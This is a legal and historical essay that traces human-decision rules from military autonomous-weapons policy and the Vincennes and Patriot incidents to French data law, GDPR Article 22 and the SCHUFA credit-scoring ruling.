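# From Weapons to Welfare and Credit: The Human-Decision Rule in Civilian Law on Automated Decisions

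## The demand for human control of weapons and its known weaknesses

A human-decision rule requires that a person, not a machine, make certain decisions, or at least be able to correct them. Armed forces have had such rules for decades, first for nuclear weapons and later for weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Civilian law now has them too. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions a computer makes alone about matters such as a person's credit or job, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to supervise certain AI systems while they run. The military rule is a good place to start because its faults are unusually well documented. People died in the cases that exposed them, and governments held inquiries.

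Engineers describe the military arrangement as a loop in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses again. A human is "in the loop" when the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when nobody steps in once the machine is running. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires when the operator is on the loop but not when the operator is in it.

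### From nuclear command to autonomous weapons

Cold War governments built warning systems that could report a nuclear attack within minutes, but they left people to decide whether to respond. One reason was that the warnings were sometimes wrong. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and its staff saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

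Petrov's case is the standard argument for keeping a human in the loop. He judged a satellite report before it reached the people with the power to launch missiles, a power he did not have. He had grounds for doubt that the satellite system lacked: he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. A person with no independent grounds for doubt would have added little.

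The United States has since put the nuclear principle in writing. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had already sought this ban in 2023.

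Human control is harder to maintain over conventional weapons than over nuclear ones. A nuclear launch is a single decision made at the top of a state, while ordinary combat involves a great many smaller decisions, some of which must be made in seconds. Armed forces had automated a few of these long before anyone spoke of "killer robots". In the 1980s, ships and air defence batteries could already fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person was too slow. By 2012, better sensors and armed drones had raised the prospect of machines that search for targets instead of only defending against attack. The principle that a person should answer for the decision to kill carried over from the nuclear case, but the procedures did not, because a president cannot be briefed before every shot in ordinary combat.

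### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the first detailed national policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, the same week that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous ones. The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, is that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this requirement almost word for word.

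The rest of the directive depends on its definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to attack it.) This includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous system is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It can still find and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over the selection.

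The label determines how closely officials review the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous system before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They must verify, among other things, that the design permits appropriate human judgment, that trained operators can readily understand the controls, and that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or else break off or request further input. Semi-autonomous systems skip this review. So do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack, as long as they target equipment, not people. The 2023 revision also exempted supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

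The directive prohibits no type of weapon system and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny, according to a commentary in Lawfare. Many people, including some inside the Pentagon, have mistaken it for a ban on certain weapons. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not cover law enforcement, border control or the CIA, even though the CIA has a history with armed drones.

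The US government said in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), that "appropriate" is "a flexible term" and that no single level of human judgment suits every case. This view has some merit, because a ship under attack from a salvo of missiles and a drone tracking one man through a town call for different kinds of human involvement, and any fixed level would be wrong for one of them. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither edition of the directive explains what an appropriate level is or who decides. A reviewer can check whether a weapon has a working off switch, but it is much less clear how the same reviewer could find that a weapon allowed too little judgment.

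The vagueness is deliberate. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), the phrase has been central to the American position in UN talks, and changing it would have been very significant. American officials also chose the word "judgment" carefully. A commander can exercise judgment well before the shot, when deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, while "control" suggests direct operation of the weapon itself.

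The directive is now under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may not be the last. The memorandum discusses the chain of command and commanders' accountability at length but does not use the phrase "human judgment".

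By contrast, the Senate committee's bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. Liang reported that it would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and would require the system to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill does not detail what the human judgment would look like. The bill's passage through Congress was uncertain. The directive's categories of autonomy are also loose. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that people conflate these categories and that they fit newer AI platforms poorly.

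### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In 2013 the British government was assuring Parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this assurance meant little until the government explained what counted as control, and it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

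The phrase rested on two premises. The first was that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable to almost everyone. The second was that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without really understanding the situation, is not in control either. The second premise was the new one. It meant that a human's presence alone did not prove control, and it turned attention to what the human knew and could do. In later papers, Article 36 listed what control requires: predictable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, time to judge and intervene, and someone accountable for the result.

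Article 36 deliberately chose an open word, "meaningful", hoping that states would agree on the need for control and then argue about its content. This worked very well as a way to start the argument, but states have not yet agreed on the content. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the phrase, many governments followed, and it later spread into European ethics documents on AI.

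The argument has taken place mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding guiding principles. Under one of these, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

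That happened again at the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states failed to adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

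The wording of the final report reflects how little the two sides agreed on. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. No treaty on autonomous weapons contains that phrase, which Article 36 coined thirteen years earlier.

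### Automation bias, the Vincennes and the Patriots

Both phrases rest on the assumption that a person who has the chance to judge will use it. Psychologists had reason to doubt this by the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. An operator may either act on a false alarm or miss a real problem because the machine raised no alarm.

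Writers on autonomous weapons often illustrate the bias with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, a computerised system for tracking and engaging aircraft. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and in the usual telling they trusted the computer over their own judgement.

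The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support that version. The recorded data showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and broadcasting a civilian identification code, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code. The inquiry attributed much of this to stress and to an expectation of attack that affected how people read their screens. Design also played some part, since the large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, and operators had to work out from changing numbers on a smaller display whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire.

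So the Vincennes shows that a person under pressure can introduce an error into a process that the machine had got right. This is as awkward for the human-decision rule as automation bias, of which the Vincennes is a poor example.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit the definition better. Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire at them with very little human input. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. The British board of inquiry found that the operators' screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. The board also found that their training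 had focused on recognising generic threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The Patriot operators who fired on the Tornado had almost no evidence on their screen that the machine was wrong. The strongest evidence was the amount of friendly air traffic. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a period when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so an operator had good reason to doubt any single alarm. But the Army had designed Patriot's procedures for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation is fatal, and had trained crews to trust the software. Having a person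 at the console had not been enough, and the task force recommended more operator involvement and control, along with the changes to displays, software and training needed to make that possible.

### Six weaknesses

The directive, the Geneva talks and the two inquiries between them expose six distinct ways in which a human-decision rule for weapons can fail.

1. The standard is left undefined. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012 without fixing a level, and states in Geneva have discussed human control since 2014 without agreeing on what it consists of.

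2. Classification offers a way out of the rule. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that finds targets and brings them to an operator's attention avoids senior review if the operator makes the final selection. Software that only draws up lists of targets may escape the directive entirely, since it does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

3. The person defers to the machine. Patriot crews in 2003 fired on friendly aircraft that their system had labelled as missiles, although nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Their training had taught them to trust the label.

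4. The person has too little time for too many cases. The Tornado's fate turned on a single minute, and the pace can be much faster. An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 of spending about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had marked, dozens of times a day; the Israeli army disputes this picture and maintains that analysts examine each target independently.

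5. The person lacks information or authority. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment, which cut it off from the wider picture of who was flying where. On the Vincennes one officer did call out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but only the captain could call off the attack.

6. The person takes the blame for failures they could not prevent, a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has named the "moral crumple zone". Directive 3000.09 puts the duty of "appropriate care" on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, and the Tornado battery's crew would have had to meet it with a false symbol, no reply to their query and a minute to think. The military record here is one of exposure to blame more than of punishment: the Pentagon disciplined nobody over the Vincennes.

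## How the demand for a human decider entered civilian law

The civilian rules closely resemble the military one but probably weren't copied from it, since France restricted automated decisions about people in January 1978, almost 35 years before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. An older military source is still possible, because Cold War governments kept people in charge of nuclear launches and aircraft engineers were arguing about the pilot's role in the 1950s. Finding out requires checking what the drafters of the civilian rules wrote and whom they cited. A footnote, a shared author or a copied sentence is good evidence of borrowing, but a similar phrase is weak evidence because people who worry about the same kind of machine often use the same words.

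### The SAFARI affair and the Tricot report

In 1974 the French press revealed SAFARI, a government project to use the social security number as the single identifier in all public files, which would have made the files easy to link. People began to fear a "hunt for the French". The government forbade its departments to link any more files without the prime minister's permission and asked a commission of twelve to propose safeguards. Bernard Tricot, a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, prepared the commission's report, which lawyers usually call the Tricot report. This history comes from CNIL's *Rapport de la Commission nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés* (1980), the first report of the data protection authority that Parliament created after the affair.

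The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) looked for people whom computers had already harmed and found few. Private agencies, for instance, were selling employers information about workers to distrust, but their files were not yet computerised. The members worried more about the future, partly because computers had a reputation for never making mistakes. They wrote that a computer will process false data or biased reasoning without any capacity for surprise, that its results will still carry authority, and that the people who use it will generally have an interest in invoking that authority. Psychologists later described automation bias as an error of judgement, but the French commission had already noticed that people sometimes defer to a computer because it suits them.

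The commission's rule for decisions is that computing is useful if a person uses it to inform and prepare a decision, not to make it, and "effectively exercises his judgement" before deciding. In the commission's view, relying entirely on the computer to judge human situations would be an abdication. It made an exception for decisions that have to be automatic. Elsewhere it gave payroll as an example of harmless processing, because a payroll program applies precise rules to objective facts and leaves little to interpret.

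The condition about effective judgement is important because it means that a person's presence is not enough. The French commission made this point about civil servants and managers 38 years before Article 36 made it about weapons operators in 2013.

The members were less sure that a real official could meet the condition. Near the end of the report they discussed systems analysis, in which specialists build a mathematical model of something like a city's transport or a river basin to predict the effects of each possible decision. The official in charge usually cannot take the model apart, and has only common sense with which to object to so much apparently scientific work. Power then passes to the specialists, and if they have quietly built the model to favour one option, the transfer becomes an abuse. This passage is about planning and policy, so reading it as a comment on credit scoring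 would be a stretch. But the official, much like the crew who shot down the Tornado, is formally in charge and lacks the information needed to disagree.

The commission admitted that it knew of no French precedent for dealing with this. It did not expect the human decider to manage alone, and it proposed that specialists disclose their data and every step of reasoning behind their programs. Officials who used such models for decisions affecting people's liberties would have to declare it and answer questions from experts appointed by a supervisory body.

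Hardly any of this has a military background. Military applications appear once in the chapters on the dangers of computing, in a list that also includes statistics and industrial management. The commission ordered studies of eleven sectors, including employment, health, tax and banking. The closest these studies came to the armed forces was the gendarmerie, which has military status but does police work. The commission's examples of possible victims are also civilian, such as a business owner who loses a loan because of a program they have never seen.

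The one indirect military connection is systems analysis, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force and Robert McNamara's Pentagon made famous in the 1960s. But this makes the military a source of the danger rather than the rule, and the commission's discussion of systems analysis does not mention its military origins.

The commission wrote that it had paid particular attention to work at the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe. In 1968, the UN General Assembly had asked for a study of how electronics might affect people's rights. One result was the United Nations' *Uses of electronics which may affect the rights of the person* (1974), dated 31 January, some weeks before the SAFARI story broke. Its section on decisions about people based on computerised data is labelled "due process issues". Due process is the legal term for fair procedure, including the chance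 to answer the case against you. So lawyers had already come to the problem from human rights law, independently of any concern about weapons.

### One word in the law of 1978

The government based its bill on the Tricot report, and Parliament, especially the Senate, widened it. Article 2 of the law of 6 January 1978 contained two prohibitions on decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. No court decision could be based on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality, and no administrative or private decision could have such processing as its *sole* (*seul*) basis.

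The word "solely" determines how a person can make a decision lawful. A judge could not base a judgment on a computer profile even in part, however carefully they considered it. A tax inspector or a bank manager could use the same profile as long as the decision also rested on something else. Parliament did not specify how much else, so an official who looked at the profile, glanced at the file and signed might well have complied. Much of the later trouble with human-decision rules comes from this wording, which gives organisations a reason to add a person but ask very little of them.

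Whereas Article 2 relied on the decider, Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were invoked against them. It applied to courts and other deciders alike. It also did not depend on the word "sole", so a person could use it even when an official had made the final decision.

When the French legislature amended the law in June 2018, it kept the stricter rule for courts but widened the exceptions for other automated decisions, according to *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018). Courts still could not base an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality.

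Weapons play no part in CNIL's history of the law. Defence appears only as one of the fields, along with state security and public safety, whose files needed their own decree.

### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

The European Union adopted the French rule in its Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR later replaced. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) identifies the French Act as the basis of the directive's Article 15 and mentions its nickname, the "Kafka provision".

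Article 15, which *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) reprints, gave every person the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". These aspects included creditworthiness, reliability and performance at work. The drafters had adopted the weaker half of the French rule, which covered officials and companies, and left out the stricter half, which covered courts. The European right therefore applied only if a decision was based "solely" on automated processing, a condition that came from the French rule.

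The European Commission had explained its reasons in 1992, when it revised the draft. It wrote that software was becoming more sophisticated and that the results looked objective and beyond dispute, so a human decision-maker might give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This reasoning is close to that of the Tricot report, and both use the word "abdicate", although the Commission did not cite the report at this point. It is also a fair description of automation bias, a term not yet in common use, though the Commission cited no psychologists.

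The Commission's explanation does not quite fit the rule. The Commission was worried about a person who takes part in a decision but defers to the computer's result. The rule, however, covered only decisions based "solely" on automatic processing, which most readers would take to mean that no person takes part. In its notes, the Commission counted a user's strict application of the computer's result as solely automatic decision-making, and added that human judgment must have its place. On that reading, an employer could not avoid the rule by having someone approve the output without examining it. But the Directive itself did not spell this out, so an employer could still try to avoid the rule by citing a reviewer's signature as proof that a person had taken part.

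The Commission's examples show how it expected the rule to work. An employer could not reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. A cash machine could refuse a customer who had gone over their credit limit, because the refusal did not involve judging anyone's personality. A bank could grant a loan based on a computer's score alone. If the score was bad, the bank had to protect the customer's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The European Parliament had wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission refused because a job-seeker is in no position to bargain. The Commission's explanation of the provision, including these examples, does not refer to weapons or military command.

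In its draft law on data protection, the Commission wrote that the share of human judgment should be in proportion to the danger to the individual. Twenty years later, a Pentagon weapons directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The similar wording is not good evidence that the directive derived from the draft law, since both express the ordinary idea that more dangerous decisions need more care.

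According to *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), some governments read Article 15 as a strict prohibition, while others read it as a right to challenge a decision and ask for a "human in the loop". The legal scholar Lee Bygrave suggested in 2001 that it might permit automated decisions as long as the person did not object. A prohibition requires the organisation to provide a human decider from the start, but under the other readings it need not do so until someone complains. Many people will never learn that a computer decided their case.

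In *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology law and policy, explained the European rule through culture. She argued that European countries created a right to a human in the loop to protect people's dignity. The United States had no such right, and its law promoted full automation as a way to show that computers were fair and objective.

Jones's account fits France better than Brussels. Article 1 of the 1978 law declared that computing must not harm human identity or human rights, which is close to the language of dignity. In 1992 the Commission gave a more practical reason, that people trust machines too much. Better training or clearer screens might correct misplaced trust, but they would not help someone who finds it degrading to have a machine judge their character.

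### Fitts's list and the engineers

Engineers had their own reasons for asking which tasks to automate and which to leave to a person, a choice they call function allocation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, a former lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. Fitts thought people were better at perception, judgment, improvisation and long-term memory, and machines were better at speed, power, calculation, repetition, short-term memory and doing several things at once. Engineers used the list for function allocation and nicknamed it HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at".

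In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, traced the modern idea of human control to this research. Koulu argued that European AI policy still depends on the assumption behind Fitts's list that one can separate what humans do from what machines do and put the humans in charge.

Koulu drew on the historian David Mindell, who showed that keeping astronauts visibly in command of the Apollo spacecraft also served a political purpose, contrasting self-reliant Americans with a supposedly over-automated Soviet enemy. Richard Horner, however, told a banquet of test pilots in 1957 that designers could sometimes include the man but leave him on the ground.

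This ancestry is partly military, given Fitts's career and the Cold War setting, but the 1951 report was about moving aircraft safely, not about weapons. Fitts asked who would do each task better, which implies that a task should pass to the machine once the machine does it better. The French commission came close to this reasoning when it wrote that even a perfected computer would miss nuances of feeling and morality. But when it called total reliance on the computer an abdication, it was making a claim about responsibility, and improving the computer does not address that claim.

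Later engineers were much less confident about the human's share of the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at both, partly because watching is boring and partly because their skills fade without practice, which they get less of as the system becomes more reliable.

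*The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) applied the same idea to legislation, arguing that lawmakers who meet a problem with automation tend to insert a human or remove one, and that the result often works against their own aim. An early example of removal is the US law of 1893 that required railways to fit automatic couplers so that workers would no longer have to join freight cars by hand. In 1894, one railway employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railways had complied, the figures were one in 357 and one in 19. Other things about railway work may have changed as well, so the couplers did not necessarily cause the extra accidents, but taking the human out of a dangerous task was not enough to make the railways safer.

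Jones used Article 15 as the European example of inserting a human into automated decisions, and doubted that it had protected anyone from human or machine error. A computer at least applies the same rules to everyone, and a right to bypass it may restore favourable treatment to the people who have always received it. This is a serious objection, although Jones offered no figures on who used the right.

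The engineers' influence on the data protection rules is hard to find. Fitts's list is older than the French law, but neither Article 2 nor the Commission's 1992 notes mention it or the research that followed. The engineers' vocabulary appears later, in the European documents on AI.

### The ethics group's footnote

The clearest case of direct borrowing from the weapons debate is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a fifteen-member group that advised the European Commission. The group wrote that the principle of meaningful human control was first suggested for future weapons, citing Article 36 in a footnote, and then applied the principle to AI in general.

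The group argued that only human beings can bear moral responsibility, so nobody can shift it onto a machine. It reasoned that being responsible for what a system does requires control over it, so humans, and not computers and their algorithms, must remain in control. The group extended this argument beyond weapons by observing that the software in autonomous weapons is "not very different" from the software in everyday civilian systems.

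That last step is weaker than the others. Similar software raises the same question in both places, but the answer may differ because the systems can leave very different room for human control. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado had one minute to decide, while an official who reviews a benefit claim may have a week to read the file and make phone calls.

The group also made a second argument, based on human dignity, for which it cited no weapons source. It argued that dignity requires "meaningful human intervention and participation" wherever people's own affairs are at stake, because it is wrong to manage people like objects or data. This argument is much closer to the European tradition that Jones described, and it would support a human-decision rule even if nobody had ever built an autonomous weapon.

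Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher who had worked on meaningful human control in the weapons debate, helped bring the phrase to Brussels. He was the group's rapporteur, the member who leads the drafting. Only weeks earlier, he and Filippo Santoni de Sio had published a philosophical account of meaningful human control that covered both weapons and self-driving cars.

The group somewhat overstated support for the principle when it reported that a majority of the states in the Geneva talks had endorsed it, because those states had not agreed on its content. It also described the principle as beginning with weapons, without mentioning that France had required human involvement in civilian decisions since 1978. The phrase "meaningful human control" did begin with weapons, but the demand for human involvement is older.

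### From control to oversight

The statement ends with nine ethical principles, none of which is called meaningful human control. The closest is autonomy, which calls for human "control over and knowledge about" autonomous systems and for users to be able to intervene or shut them down. This matters because the principles were the part of the statement that the next group of advisers took up.

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The experts cited the ethics group's nine principles and said they were building on them. A documented chain therefore runs from Article 36 through the ethics group to the guidelines, but the phrase "meaningful human control" had largely dropped out by then. The passages on human oversight, which Koulu quoted at length, refer instead to leaving "meaningful opportunity for human choice" and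 to "human oversight". The guidelines discuss autonomous weapons in a separate list of worrying uses of AI, where the experts backed the European Parliament's call for action against such weapons.

Other vocabulary did come through. The experts wrote about the "allocation of functions between humans and AI systems", which is the engineers' term from the tradition of Fitts's list. They also used the language of the loop, with changes:

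| Term | In the weapons debate | In the 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The machine waits for a person's approval before it acts | A person can intervene in every decision cycle |
| Human on the loop | The machine acts while a person watches and can stop it | A person can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation |
| Human in command | Not one of the standard categories | A person oversees the system's overall activity and wider effects, and decides whether and how to use it |

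The civilian versions are looser than the military ones. A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire until someone approves, but a civilian operator need only be able to intervene in every cycle and may never do so. The guidelines also allow a human on the loop to do part of the work at the design stage, long before the system is used on any particular person. Engineers in many fields use these terms, so their appearance in the guidelines does not prove that the experts took them from the military.

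The Commission repeated the expert group's recommendations almost word for word in a policy paper of April 2019, as Koulu noted. It drew on them again in its White Paper on AI of February 2020, where the passage on human oversight opens with the guidelines' sentence that oversight helps to ensure that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy. Such copying is firm evidence that the Commission took its wording from the expert group. The Commission said that the White Paper did not deal with AI for military purposes. The paper called for "appropriate involvement by human beings" in high-risk uses, another phrase that resembles the Pentagon's, but it did not cite the Pentagon as a source.

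The White Paper gave examples of four kinds of oversight. The rejection of a claim for social security benefits might take effect only after a person had reviewed it. The rejection of a credit card application might take effect at once, provided that a person could review it afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button, or its designers might make it stop by itself when its sensors became unreliable.

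The credit card example resembles the Commission's loan example of 1992 but offers the applicant a weaker safeguard. In 1992 the Commission suggested that the bank withhold its final answer until a person had studied the case, whereas in the 2020 example the applicant might be refused first and have to ask for a person later. The driverless car example is closer to a supervised weapon, since a person watches the machine in motion and can stop it. The Commission then included human oversight in its proposal for the AI Act, as Article 14.

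Koulu's main criticism was that the European documents of 2018 and 2019 present human control as an effective protection, although decades of research show that people are poor supervisors of automated systems. Koulu therefore suggested that the purpose of emphasizing human control might be to make automated decisions seem legitimate.

The criticism is fair about the missing research, but it overstates the expert group's confidence in human supervision. The group acknowledged that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and it asked for more testing and stricter governance wherever people could exercise less oversight.

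### Borrowed words and separate rules

The claim that the human-decision rule migrated from weapons is therefore wrong about data protection and partly right about AI policy. The French prohibition came out of a quarrel over government files, and it led to Article 15 and then to Article 22 GDPR. The ethics group took a phrase and an argument about responsibility from the weapons debate, which gave new support to a demand already in European law. Engineers contributed the image of the loop and the habit of dividing tasks between people and machines, though it is often impossible to tell whether a particular drafter picked these up from aviation, the military or general use.

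Later scholarship has made the separate histories look like one. Jones opened the 2015 article with the version of the Vincennes story in which the crew would not challenge their computer, and reached Article 15 about twenty pages later. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, discussed lethal drones and cancer diagnosis together. They also described a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the engineers' slogan, in which policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to make up for it. Such comparisons are useful because the same failure can occur in both settings, but they are not evidence that one rule came from the other. American readers may also think the civilian rule is newer than it is. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, called the right "novel" when the French version was 42 years old.

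The members of the French commission had lived through the Cold War, and ten years before they met, Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* had shown audiences a doomsday machine that nobody could switch off. Such fears probably affected how people thought about computers and decisions, but the effect cannot be measured from a statute. The negotiations over the Directive are easier to investigate because CIPIL, a law centre at Cambridge, has collected drafting papers from those years, including some that officials had marked as restricted. A reference to weapons or nuclear command in these papers would change the account of Article 15, but not that of the French law on which it was based.

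## The European right against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied across the European Union since May 2018, when it replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Directive. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The other paragraphs set out when an organisation may still make such a decision and how it must then protect the person.

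Suppose that Anna applies to a bank for a loan. The bank asks a credit agency about her, the agency's software calculates a score for how likely she is to repay, and the bank turns her down. A court deciding whether Article 22 protects her would ask:

1. Did anyone make a "decision" about her?
2. Did the decision rest solely on automated processing?
3. Did it have a legal effect on her, or a similarly significant one?
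4. If so, does an exception allow it?
5. If an exception applies, did Anna get the safeguards that come with it?

If the answer to any of questions 1 to 3 is no, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, confirmed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the most important case on the article. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved.

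### Decision, automation and effect

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example, so the bank's refusal of Anna's loan can count as a decision. Recitals, which form the preamble to an EU law, help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own. The agency's score is harder to classify, because the agency only produces a number and the bank grants or refuses the loan.

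The bank's refusal was solely automated if a computer compared Anna's score with a threshold and emailed her a rejection, but not if a loan officer read her file and turned her down for reasons of their own. The refusal is harder to classify if the officer rejects everyone below the threshold without looking further, and regulators have had to develop a test for when such a person's involvement is real.

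Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. The word "including" suggests that the article can also cover decisions that involve no such evaluation. That would make it wider than the 1995 rule, which in the Commission's view did not cover a cash machine's refusal to pay out. But recital 71 describes these decisions as "evaluating personal aspects", so the point is arguable. Anna's case is not affected, because a credit score is profiling on either reading.

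A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, as when a computer cancels a benefit. An effect can also be "similarly significant" without changing the person's legal position. Anna had no right to a loan, so the bank took no right away from her, but the credit example in the recital shows the drafters meant to protect people like her.

The bar for a significant effect may be quite low. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, and the judges answered the Austrian court's questions on the assumption that Article 22 applied. But nobody had asked them whether refusing such a small contract affected the customer significantly enough, so the case is weak authority on that point.

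### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The facts of SCHUFA are close to Anna's. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

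The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. SCHUFA argued that only its customers made decisions, which would put its scoring outside Article 22. The court doubted this argument and asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that SCHUFA's credit scoring was itself an automated decision. The judges thought "decision" was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores by profiling. The score affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank that receives a poor score refuses the loan in almost all cases.

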